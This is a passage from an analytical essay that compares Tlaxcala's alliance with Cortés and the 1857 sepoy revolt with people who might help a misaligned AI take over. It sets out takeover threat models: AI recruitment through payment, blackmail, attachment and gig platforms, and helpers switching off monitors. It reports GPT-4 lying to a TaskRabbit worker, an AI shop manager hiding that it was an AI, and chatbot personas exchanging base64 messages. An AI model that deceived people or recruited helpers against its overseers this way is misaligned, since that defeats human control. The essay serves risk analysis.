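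Hassig doubts the story for several reasons. Cortés, whose account is the earliest, doesn't mention any desertion or execution, and the detailed accounts come from decades later. A general had little reason to march with an army for three days and then go home without it, especially if he meant to seize power. If he had been in league with the Mexica, as some chroniclers claimed, he could have crossed to Tenochtitlan more quickly and safely. The warriors who left in July went unpunished, though their departure harmed the siege much more than the absence of one commander.

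Hassig thinks Cortés had Xicotencatl killed for political reasons. Maxixcatl had died of smallpox in December 1520, leaving a son of twelve or thirteen as his heir. This made Xicotencatl and his father the leading power in Tlaxcala just as Cortés was about to risk everything on the siege. By spring Cortés had other allies and his ships, and Xicotencatl was within reach at Texcoco. The accuser, Chichimecatecuhtli, was Xicotencatl's old rival and stood to replace him as commander.

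Hassig's case against the standard story is stronger than his case for the alternative, which depends largely on who benefited. Xicotencatl could have deserted even if his rivals wanted him to. There is also no record of him acting against the Spaniards in the four months after Maxixcatl's death, when he had his best chance. Hassig takes this as a sign that he had opposed them mainly to compete with Maxixcatl. If so, Cortés killed a man who was no longer a threat.

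Whichever version is right, the execution shows that Cortés used fear as well as shared interests to keep the alliance together. He could risk this because Tlaxcala was too divided to respond as one. Hassig notes that Ocotelolco, the province of Maxixcatl and Chichimecatecuhtli, was dominant in Tlaxcala in the early colonial period.

### What the allies received

The historian Charles Gibson argues in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that Tlaxcala's famous privileges were worth less than they seem. The Tlaxcalans had petitioned for nearly all of them. Many were purely honorary, and officials ignored others or soon stopped observing them. The exemption from tribute would have been the most valuable, but Tlaxcalans paid tribute every year from 1521. They also had to work on projects outside the province, including Puebla's cathedral, despite a privilege that excused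 them.

Gibson nevertheless describes the middle of the century as a good time for Tlaxcala's nobles. There were few Spaniards in the province, the native town council was strong, and he sometimes has the impression that the nobles were exploiting the Spaniards rather than the reverse. He excludes the commoners from this description. By the end of the century, more Spaniards and people of mixed ancestry had moved in, epidemics had killed much of the native population, and cattle were trampling the crops. When the native officials couldn't deliver the tribute, the Spaniards jailed them, and the local government stopped working for many months.

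For well over two centuries, the Tlaxcalans reminded the Spanish Crown of their service and asked for privileges in return. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a collection of their royal privileges dated 1732 to 1808.

Huejotzingo did worse. It became part of Cortés's estates, and colonial administrators overtaxed it while he was away in 1529 and 1530. The townspeople joined Cortés in suing them, and the king upheld the judgement in 1538, according to *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*, the Library of Congress's description of a document from the case. World History Commons reports that he ordered two thirds of the tribute returned. But in 1560 the town protested, unsuccessfully, against a new assessment of 14,800 pesos a year, about seven times the old figure of 2,050. The Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* recalls that Cortés, who had died in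 1547, had promised to speak for the town, and adds, "But perhaps before you he forgot us."

Their letter also shows how allies competed after the war. The council claimed that Huejotzingo had welcomed the Spaniards without a fight and had never abandoned them. The second claim conflicts with Díaz's account of July 1521. The council also wrote that the Tlaxcalans had attacked the Spaniards for fifteen days and often ran away, and that several of their nobles had been hanged for fighting badly. The remark about the hangings may be based on Xicotencatl's death, but the council was a rival of the Tlaxcalans and wanted its taxes reduced.

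Huejotzingo says it came in peace, while Tlaxcala fought the Spanish hard before joining them and got more from them. Two towns are too few to support much of a conclusion, particularly as Tlaxcala was larger and sent more men. Gibson thinks Tlaxcala's numbers and its skill in using its own history distinguished it from the other allies. Still, being friendly from the start didn't protect Huejotzingo once the Spanish no longer needed its help.

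### Joining early

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel considers what the peoples of Mexico should have done. She came to the subject through a novel, partly because of its possible bearing on AI, and doesn't claim to be an expert. She was most struck that the best response remains unclear even with centuries of hindsight. Killing Cortés might have delayed the conquest, but perhaps also led to a worse invasion later. Allying quickly with the Spanish might have saved lives. Tlaxcala got some benefits from its alliance, including somewhat better jobs and the right to bear arms, and Zabel asks whether these made other groups worse off or whether everyone could have been a bit better off by doing the same.

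A commenter thought an early alliance with the Spaniards still looked like a fairly robust strategy, since they didn't intend genocide, had a legalistic culture and mainly wanted trade and recognition of their king. Zabel replied that they also wanted gold and forced labour, and that nobody in Mexico could have known how much Spanish law would restrain a man acting without permission. Huejotzingo's history gives some support to both views, because its people won a case in a Spanish court, but the case was about how much tribute the Spaniards could take from them.

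A simple game shows how joining an invader can be good for each group individually but bad for all of them together. Two groups each decide whether to resist the invader or join it. The numbers show how well each group does in the end.

| | Group B resists | Group B joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A resists** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Group A joins** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

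If B resists, A gets 4 by joining and 3 by resisting. If B joins, A gets 1 by joining and 0 by resisting. Joining is better for A by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both join and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by resisting together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter's advice is sound for either group alone, and the objection about others' expense is also sound, because A's joining lowers B's payoff by three points whatever B does.

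The game fits Tlaxcala's incentives better than its circumstances. A payoff of 3 for joint resistance makes sense only if both groups would live reasonably well once the invader was gone. But the Mexica would still have surrounded Tlaxcala, and the old war would presumably have resumed. If joint resistance was worth only 1 to Tlaxcala, then it lost nothing by joining the invader, even if everyone else joined too. In that case Tlaxcala faced no dilemma, and it was the Mexica who stood to lose from its choice.

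The Mexica could have tried to change these payoffs. Some later writers claim that they offered to share their empire with Tlaxcala in return for an alliance against the Spaniards. Suppose that, with the original numbers, the Mexica promised Tlaxcala two of their three points if both resisted. Tlaxcala would expect 3 + 2q from resisting, where q is the probability that the Mexica would keep the promise, and 4 from joining Cortés. Resisting is better only if q is above one half. After nearly sixty years of war, few Tlaxcalans could have thought the Mexica that likely to keep their promise.

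The game also applies only if resisting together would work in the long run. Townsend thinks the gap in technology meant that this expedition or a later one was bound to defeat the Mexica, and Zabel considers their long-run prospects very slim. If they are right, the 3s in the table are too high. Zabel suggests that delay could still have helped, because with a few more years the Mexica might have learned enough about Europeans to trade with them as somewhat less junior partners.

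Finally, a single set of payoffs can't represent a result that kept changing. Around 1550, Tlaxcala's nobles might have put their payoff close to 4. Fifty years later, with their officials in jail, it looked more like 1. By then the Mexica had also joined the Spaniards, and Gibson mentions that they fought beside them in later campaigns, much as Tlaxcala had after its own defeat.

### The sepoys and 1857

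The East India Company's Indian soldiers, or sepoys, fought for wages and stayed largely loyal for most of a century. Tlaxcala had joined Cortés as a state, whereas the Company hired sepoys individually and gave them regular pay and the prospect of a pension. Some troops mutinied, including a group at Barrackpore in 1824 who had been ordered to Burma, but the Company suppressed these mutinies, and Indian soldiers did most of the fighting in its wars of conquest.

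At the beginning of 1857 the East India Company's territories had between 230,000 and 310,000 Indian soldiers and between 40,000 and 50,000 Europeans, or about five to eight Indians for each European. The Company kept separate armies for Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Sepoys in the Bengal Army had grown more resentful because they had lost extra allowances for serving in newly annexed provinces and new recruits had to agree to serve overseas. In 1856 the Company also annexed Awadh, the kingdom many of them came from. Then a rumour spread that the cartridges for a new rifle, which soldiers had to bite open, were greased with beef fat, which was offensive to Hindus, and pork fat, which was offensive to Muslims.

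On 10 May 1857, soldiers at Meerut freed 85 comrades imprisoned for refusing the cartridges, killed some Europeans and set off for Delhi. The revolt spread through much of northern India, and the British took more than a year to put it down. Only 12 of the Bengal Army's 74 regular infantry regiments survived into the army that replaced it. Many of the others had mutinied, and the British disarmed or disbanded most of the rest. But only a few units of the Bombay Army rebelled, and the Madras Army's infantry regiments stayed loyal.

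A rough calculation shows how quickly such an army can stop being an asset. With 23,000 Europeans and 135,000 Indians in the Bengal Army's area, the British side starts with 158,000 soldiers. If half of the Indian soldiers rebel, it falls to 90,500 and faces 67,500 of its own former soldiers, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. If the British then disarm half of the remaining Indian soldiers because they can't tell who will rebel next, they are left with 56,750 and are outnumbered. Disarming loyal soldiers also pushed some waverers into revolt, which this calculation leaves out.

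The British won partly by bringing in reinforcements and partly by finding new allies. Fewer than half of the troops who stormed Delhi in September 1857 were British. Many of the others were Sikhs and other Punjabis, whose country the Company had conquered only eight years earlier with the help of the Bengal Army. They had little sympathy for that army's rebelling sepoys, or for the Mughal emperor the rebels had restored, because his ancestors had persecuted the Sikhs. Nepal also sent Gurkha troops. The rebellion gave the Company's former enemies a chance to take revenge and be paid for it, and the Company exploited this as readily as Cortés had exploited Tlaxcala's war with the Mexica.

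Large numbers of sepoys turned on the East India Company in 1857, a hundred years after Plassey. For a conquest to succeed, local helpers need to stay loyal only until the people who might have resisted can no longer undo it. The British may not have reached that point by 1857. After the revolt, the Crown took over from the Company. To guard against another revolt, it aimed for no more than about two Indian soldiers to each British one in Bengal and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands.

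## Who might knowingly help a misaligned AI

The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they wanted to defeat an old enemy, and the sepoys served the East India Company for wages and a pension. A misaligned AI seeking knowing helpers would need people with similarly strong reasons. Nobody has knowingly helped an AI take over, so the evidence on whether such people exist is indirect. Some of it comes from what people have done, such as spying for a foreign government or campaigning for a chatbot. The rest comes from surveys and speeches, which are weaker evidence because most people who express a view in a survey would not go to prison for it.

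Someone who takes an AI's money or passes on its messages counts as a knowing helper if they realise that an AI is behind the work, even if they don't understand its ultimate goals. The Tlaxcalans similarly helped the Spanish without foreseeing Spanish rule.

### Money

Espionage is the best-documented case of people secretly working against their own side. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and works out their motives from published sources. The table shows how many had each as their only or main motive, grouped by the year they began.

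| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please someone) | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Money was the leading motive in every period, and the sums could be small. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 papers for a contact in China between 1997 and 2008, some of them containing classified information. He was paid $800 to $1,500 for each, or at most $45,000 in total. The friend who passed the papers on told Fondren they were going to Taiwan, but Herbig doubts that he believed this, because he had met the contact in China and played golf with him. An AI's paid helper might likewise accept a cover story he had good reason to doubt, and it would be hard to say whether he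 was helping knowingly.

Payment is a limited motive for helping with a takeover, because money is worth having only if the helper can still spend it afterward. A paid helper would have to expect to be able to spend it, or not believe that a takeover was coming. In practice, most paid helpers would probably know about one task and not ask about the rest.

The 209 are also a tiny minority. Taylor and Snow, who studied Cold War spies, estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, an AI company with 5,000 employees would have at most a 5 per cent chance of employing a traitor. But an AI that could approach a billion people might find up to 10,000.

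Both results are rough. Herbig's cases include only people the authorities identified, and if they catch only one traitor in ten, the company's chance rises to about 39 per cent. Governments also vet people before giving them access, which should make them more loyal than the general public. The rate is also low partly because foreign agents approach few people. An AI could make far more offers than any intelligence service, though 60 per cent of the offenders since 1990 had volunteered without an offer.

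Taylor and Snow thought money was becoming more important as a motive and ideology less so. Herbig's figures for the years since 1990 show the opposite, with divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause) almost as common a motive as money. Part of the change is due to Herbig's wider definition of espionage, which includes leaks and illegal exports. An earlier report in the same series, from the US Defense Department's research centre PERSEREC, connects the rise with more offenders who were naturalised citizens and had ties abroad. An AI has no homeland or relatives to inspire loyalty, so ties of that kind are little help in predicting who would assist one. Loyalty to a cause is a better guide, and people who act on it can be recruited for little money. Of the 94 offenders in the study who received no payment, about a quarter spied from ideology or divided loyalties and never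 asked for any.

### Fear and blackmail

Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 spies, and all five began spying before 1980. Herbig's sources might have missed some cases, but arrested spies have a strong incentive to say they were forced, so the low figure is fairly believable. Blackmail may be rare because the victim can end it by confessing, which exposes the blackmailer to the authorities.

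Like a foreign agent, an AI that blackmails people would risk being reported each time. It might know more secrets than a foreign agent does, since people confide in chatbots, and it could threaten many people at once, but each new victim is another person who might report it. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the threat, the chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ for n victims, which is 37 per cent for 100 victims and under 1 per cent for 500. Blackmail is therefore better suited to getting help from one particular person than to recruiting many people.

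Threats can also be made openly. Cortés burned villages around Tlaxcala while its rulers were deciding whether to make peace. An AI could threaten whole communities this way only if it could already hurt them, so people are more likely to help it out of fear late in a takeover than at the start.

### Attachment to a particular AI

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users regarded as a friend or partner. Some grieved as though a person had died, and a user campaign got the model restored within days. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Lopez places the campaign within a wider pattern that Lopez found by reading hundreds of accounts on Reddit.

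Typically, users announce in the spring of 2025 that they have "awakened" a persona in the chatbot, a named character that claims to be conscious. Soon nearly everything they post is about the persona or written by it. They publish its manifestos and spread what Lopez calls seeds, prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some also share files that allow the persona to continue on another company's model, often at the persona's suggestion. Others campaign for AI rights or set up forums. When moderators delete their posts, many carry on elsewhere.

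Some users passed on messages they probably couldn't read. In one exchange that Lopez found, two personas began writing in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and their users presumably kept copying the messages back and forth. The decoded text was mostly harmless and included commitments to non-violence, but the users couldn't have known that unless they decoded it too.

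These people knowingly did real work for a chatbot, which is evidence of action and not just sympathy. But the work was legal, mostly consisted of posting text, and was rare. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and some tens of thousands. ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users at the time, so even 50,000 cases would be about one for every 14,000 users. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* is also one person's reading of public posts, with few full transcripts to show how the relationships began.

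Commenters disagreed with Lopez about these users' motives. One thought they might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would make it misguided altruism, not parasitism. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of it, and that the AI had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. Another commenter said the impulse came from the users and the chatbot amplified ideas they already had. Motive affects how long such helpers would stay. An altruist should stop on learning that the AI means harm, whereas someone who enjoys being chosen might look for reasons to continue. Lopez reports that many users did recover, most often after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie.

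The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is the clearest case of people acting for a particular AI and changing what its developer did. Most of them presumably wanted the model back for their own sake, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to please its customers. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also says that users sent OpenAI employees death threats in the model's own words. That would be a much more serious step, but the essay mentions it only in passing and at second hand.

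Milder attachment is common. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of surveys and discussions in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 67 per cent used AI for emotional support at least monthly and that 11 per cent would personally consider a romantic relationship with one. It also states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, but the detailed result is that 36 per cent had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, which people can feel without believing that the AI is conscious. These questions did not cover what people would do for an AI.

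The same surveys found that about 55 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. If a developer announced that its AI was dangerous and had to be shut down, some users might therefore believe the AI rather than the company.

### Belief that AI would govern better

In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 37 per cent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, an earlier summary from the same organisation, reports that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds of about 1,000 people between March and August 2025.

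The organisation's better-known claim, that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives, seems to combine two separate results. According to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to. From these figures alone, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent. That round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The comparison is also a little unfair to politicians, who have to decide between people with opposing interests, while a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time.

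Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 1,496 likely American voters under 40. Forty-one per cent supported taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, and 49 per cent opposed it. Thirty-six per cent would let an AI determine people's rights, and 35 per cent would let one control the world's largest militaries.

The survey's wording encouraged agreement. Before the first question, the pollster told respondents that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians. Each proposal began "If AI continues to improve", and the military one was presented as a way to reduce deaths in war. *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*, the pollster's own article, names the Heartland Institute, a conservative think tank, as its partner in the survey. Only 20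 per cent of respondents strongly supported the most popular proposal.

Other surveys asked about specific decisions and got very different answers. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. It covered decisions about hiring, bank lending, university admissions, parole and which hospital patients to treat first. For each, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision, and 45 to 54 per cent wanted AI kept out altogether. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. Twenty-three per cent answered a great deal or a fair amount, and 64 per cent not much or not at all.

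Age explains some of the gap, since Rasmussen Reports excluded everyone over 39, but probably not all of it. It is easier to prefer an imaginary AI to a disappointing legislature than to let a real AI decide on your own loan. Much of the support for government by AI may be dissatisfaction with government by people. That dissatisfaction is still useful to a newcomer seeking allies. The Totonacs, for example, first turned to Cortés because they resented Aztec rule.

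Supporting a proposal for AI government isn't the same as helping a misaligned AI, since nearly all of these respondents presumably had in mind a system that works as intended. But acting on sympathy takes less courage than acting on the other motives, because voters could do it legally and in secret. If a majority voted to give an AI authority over policy or the armed forces, the AI would not need spies or fighters, and people could learn its goals too late. Albania took a very small step in this direction in September 2025, when its government appointed a chatbot named Diella as minister responsible for public procurement.

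### Belief that AI should succeed humanity

A few people go further and think AI should replace humanity. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises meetings on the subject, wants to create a "worthy successor". In a June 2025 WIRED article, partly reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella describes an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". At a later meeting in New York, Faggella objected to tying all moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" (Samuel 2026, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*). Faggella thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be the best carrier for it.

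Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for opposing a future run by digital minds.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion with less enthusiasm. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argues that no single authority can decide humanity's future, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. Sutton therefore sees succession to digital intelligence, or to people enhanced by it, as inevitable. Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of the interview, describes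 the change as potentially positive. His argument is mainly a prediction, and someone could accept every step and still try to delay the outcome.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York meeting, along with people from think tanks that influence American policy. This is the most worrying fact about AI succession for anyone counting an AI's potential helpers, because a few employees with access to its training or security could help it more than thousands of admirers could. But attendance is weak evidence that someone supports AI succession. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. There is also no sign that a successionist has sabotaged a safety measure or helped an AI escape.

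A successionist might refuse to help a particular misaligned AI. Faggella wants a worthy successor, and an AI that filled the universe with something pointless would not qualify. To win such a person over, the AI would have to seem conscious and wise, whether or not it was, so Faggella's condition protects much less against an AI that lies than against one that is openly indifferent to value. Samuel reports that successionists think it wrong to align AIs with human values. Someone who holds that view and works on safety could help a misaligned AI by not trying very hard.

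No pollster seems to have asked people directly whether AI should replace humanity. The most closely related surveys suggest that few would welcome it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64 per cent of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the Quinnipiac poll also found widespread concern.

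In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit expects more people to believe that humanity's replacement by AI is desirable, heroic or inevitable, because this belief relieves the pain of thinking about AI's risks. The mechanism is plausible, but people who adopt the belief for comfort may not be ready to take risks for an AI.

### Scattered helpers and an organised ally

The table compares these people with the Tlaxcalans. The last row covers a government or company that relies on an AI to beat a rival.

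| Helper | Grievance | Expected reward | Knowledge of the partner's aims | Able to act as an organised body | Able to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Long war with the Mexica | Security, territory, privileges | Partial | Yes, with its own army | Yes, at first |
| Paid helper | Often none | Money | Usually little | No | Yes, but may face prosecution |
| Blackmailed helper | Mainly against the AI | Silence | Usually little | No | Only by confessing or accepting exposure |
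| Attached user | Against the developer | The AI's company and survival | What the AI tells them | Loosely, online | Yes, but with grief |
| Supporter of AI government | Against politicians | Better decisions | Assumed to be good | As voters | Until the AI holds power |
| Successionist | Against human control of AI | A better future for minds in general | Assumed to be worthy | A small network | Yes |
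| Government or company with a rival | Against the rival | Victory or profit | Partial | Yes | Less and less |

The biggest difference between Tlaxcala and an AI's individual helpers is organisation. Tlaxcala's rulers argued among themselves, but once they had decided, thousands of warriors marched, whatever each of them thought of the Spaniards. An AI that wanted as many individual helpers would have to win over each one, and any of them could report it. Tlaxcala also had food, a refuge and experienced commanders. Ten thousand sympathisers spread over a hundred countries would have no territory, and most would lack any skill or access that an AI would need.

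An AI might supply some of the missing organisation by assigning tasks and putting helpers in touch with one another. The personas that Lopez describes led users to set up forums and share material. But Lopez wasn't sure that they shared a coherent ideology, and thought their plans for a new civilisation were silly and not seriously meant to be realistic. More capable AIs would presumably plan better. So far, though, the only organised effort that achieved much was the campaign for GPT-4o, which only asked a company to sell its customers something they wanted.

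Scattered helpers do have one advantage for an AI, because people who have never met can't bargain or rebel as a group. The AI would have less to fear from them and less reason to keep its promises. Tlaxcala, by contrast, demanded better terms when the Spaniards were at their weakest, and the sepoys who rebelled together in 1857 nearly ended British rule in northern India.

Numbers also matter less where one person has the right access. John Walker, a US Navy radioman who handled secret codes, spied for about 20 years with only a small ring of accomplices. An AI that needed someone to copy its software or switch off a monitoring system might need only one or two people. The difference between Tlaxcala and scattered individuals is therefore a strong reason not to count sympathisers in an AI's headcount, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few of them could be decisive.

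### Governments and companies with rivals

A government or company is a much closer match for Tlaxcala. It can commit thousands of people at once, including many who would never have volunteered. It doesn't need to like the AI, since wanting to beat another government or company may be enough reason to help it.

Rivalry with China gives American officials a motive to build and use AI quickly. According to a news story that The Greek Courier (March 2026) reproduced, elected officials of both major American parties had promoted the promise of AI and stressed the need to secure progress ahead of China. This doesn't show that any official would keep using a system they believed to be misaligned, and officials who don't suspect misalignment are not knowing helpers.

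The important case is a government that suspects its AI and uses it anyway. Suppose officials think they have a 60 per cent chance of losing to a rival without the AI and a 10 per cent chance with it. Let defeat cost them 1 and an AI takeover cost them c, and let p be the chance that relying on the AI leads to a takeover. Treating the two dangers as separate, relying on it looks better to them if

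0.1 + pc < 0.6,

or pc < 0.5. If they think a takeover would be twice as bad as defeat, they should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. If they think it would be ten times as bad, they should accept up to 5 per cent. They would accept more if the rival's AI might also take over, because giving up their own would then remove only part of the danger. And c includes only their own losses, although a takeover would harm everyone else too.

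These numbers are invented, but they show how a government could knowingly take a serious risk of helping a misaligned AI even if it had no sympathy for the AI. Tlaxcala made a similar choice when it was slowly losing its war.

Companies have already released models with known faults, though much milder ones than a model having plans of its own. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* describes how, in April 2025, OpenAI's safety team objected that a new version of GPT-4o was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users who tested it came back more often, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company withdrew it within days, after complaints. Unlike the surveys, this case involves an actual decision, and one the company could still reverse.

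A government's ability to switch off its AI may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, voting and consumer choice become weaker checks, and institutions depend less on the people they are supposed to serve. A government in that position might still have the legal right to switch off its AI, but few staff who could do the work without it. If its rival also relied on AI, switching off could mean immediate defeat. Officials might therefore get good evidence that their AI was misaligned only after they could no longer safely stop using it.

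## People who might help an AI without knowing it

Unlike a government that knowingly relies on an AI it distrusts, many people could help an AI without knowing it. They might take a harmless-looking job without asking who it is for, believe a lie about the client, or follow the orders of an institution whose decisions an AI is shaping. How much they would add to the AI's side depends on what they could find out and how they would respond.

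### Odd jobs for an unseen client

AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves, can already hire people. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened for this purpose in February 2026, lets an agent post a task, choose a worker and pay, all through software. By early December, the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised over 787,000 profiles.

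The jobs have been few and odd. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, describes someone who earned $70 by standing in central Budapest for two hours with a sign announcing that an AI had hired them, but the client was an artist trying out the site. Another person earned €9 by filming themselves walking in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes, and the listing gave no reason. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

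In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 listings from the end of May, all but one from RentAHuman. The platforms labelled the client as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, which came from only 20 account names. Three quarters of those 72 were requests for something in the physical world, often field research, compared with 45 per cent of the listings from humans. Nobody had verified the labels. The listings show what clients asked for rather than what workers did, and more than half had already been cancelled.

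An earlier count found more automation by checking how each listing reached the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings collected in February, 99 of which had come through software instead of the website. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart. A person can post through software too, so this doesn't prove that an AI chose the tasks. One task was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another group of listings had workers phone a public library and send the answers straight to a computer program. The median pay was $25. The site described the client as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software, so workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them.

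Many of these tasks may never have led to paid work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. A reporter also went unpaid, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). But the site claimed 539,000 registered workers when its listings offered 12,049 places, or about 45 workers for each place. An AI with money would probably have little trouble finding people willing to do a small job for a stranger.

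An AI shop manager called Luna has got people to do more real work. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, leased a shop in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them afterwards, and also found a contractor to build the furniture. Luna then hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026).

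Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But the shop is openly AI-run, so anyone who took a job there would soon have found out. One employee was scheduled for at least 23 shifts and lost the job for being late to 17 of them. Evidently, people don't always leave when they learn that their boss is an AI, at least when a human company guarantees their wages, as Andon Labs does.

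### Lies about the client

The best-known case of an AI lying to a worker occurred in 2023, while the testing organisation ARC Evals was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces the exchange. The researchers told the model to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 offered $20 on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and a worker opened the account. When the login page showed another puzzle, a researcher hinted that the worker could help again. The worker solved it, then asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment and sent the next puzzle the site had shown. The worker solved that one too, but it had already timed out.

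GPT-4 came up with the excuse, but people had supplied the plan, a false name and the hint, and a researcher operated the browser. The worker's part is more informative. He suspected the truth, asked directly and accepted a one-line answer, probably because he had so little at stake.

Russian intelligence services have shown that people will also commit crimes for a client they have never met. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents of Russian-sponsored sabotage and similar acts in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95 per cent had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Nearly all were paid, and money was the most common motive. Recruiters often began with a small, simple task and moved on to arson or explosives as the pay rose.

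The pay was usually low. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job, and most of these received a few hundred euros. Charter 97 (2026) reports offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes. A report quoted by the radio station Fosse 107 calls such recruits "agents for a day" and describes payment in cryptocurrency, which is hard to trace.

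Recruits varied in how much they knew. ICCT identifies 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, all but one of whom knew they were working for Russian intelligence. So at least 25 of the 172, or 15 per cent, knew who the client was. Recruits under 21 often didn't. Some channels on the messaging service Telegram posed as British far-right groups and offered £2,500 for burning a police vehicle and £100 for videos of vandalism at mosques. Anyone who accepted would have known they were committing a crime but could have been wrong about who was behind it. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* describes a Telegram recruiting post with footage of sabotage in Romania that never happened.

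These are small numbers for a campaign that a large state has run for four years, although many perpetrators are never identified. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025. The recruits also often fail. Kinga Redlowska, who studies illicit finance, argues in RUSI's *Russia's 'disposable' saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026) that even failed attacks serve Russia by spreading fear and using up security resources. An AI that wanted disorder could benefit in the same way, but one that needed a particular machine built or cable cut would get much less from such recruits.

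Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean IT workers did steadier work. The North Koreans applied for remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. Each company posted a laptop to what it believed was the new employee's home, where the host plugged it in and installed software that let the real worker operate it from abroad. Christina Chapman, who did this from her home in Arizona, helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, which brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, which is probably roughly what she had earned.

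Chapman knew the work was illegal, and wrote in one message that she could go to federal prison for falsifying documents. But the fraud, identity theft and money laundering she admitted to didn't require her to know that the workers were North Korean. Three other American men pleaded guilty that November to lending their identities and hosting laptops for workers they knew were overseas. One, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others received $4,500 and $3,450.

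An AI might want services such as a postal address, a face for an identity check and somebody to plug in a computer. People who provide these illegally are less likely than ordinary contractors to go to the police when they learn that the client is an AI, because they would have to confess to their own crimes, but they might stop helping it.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

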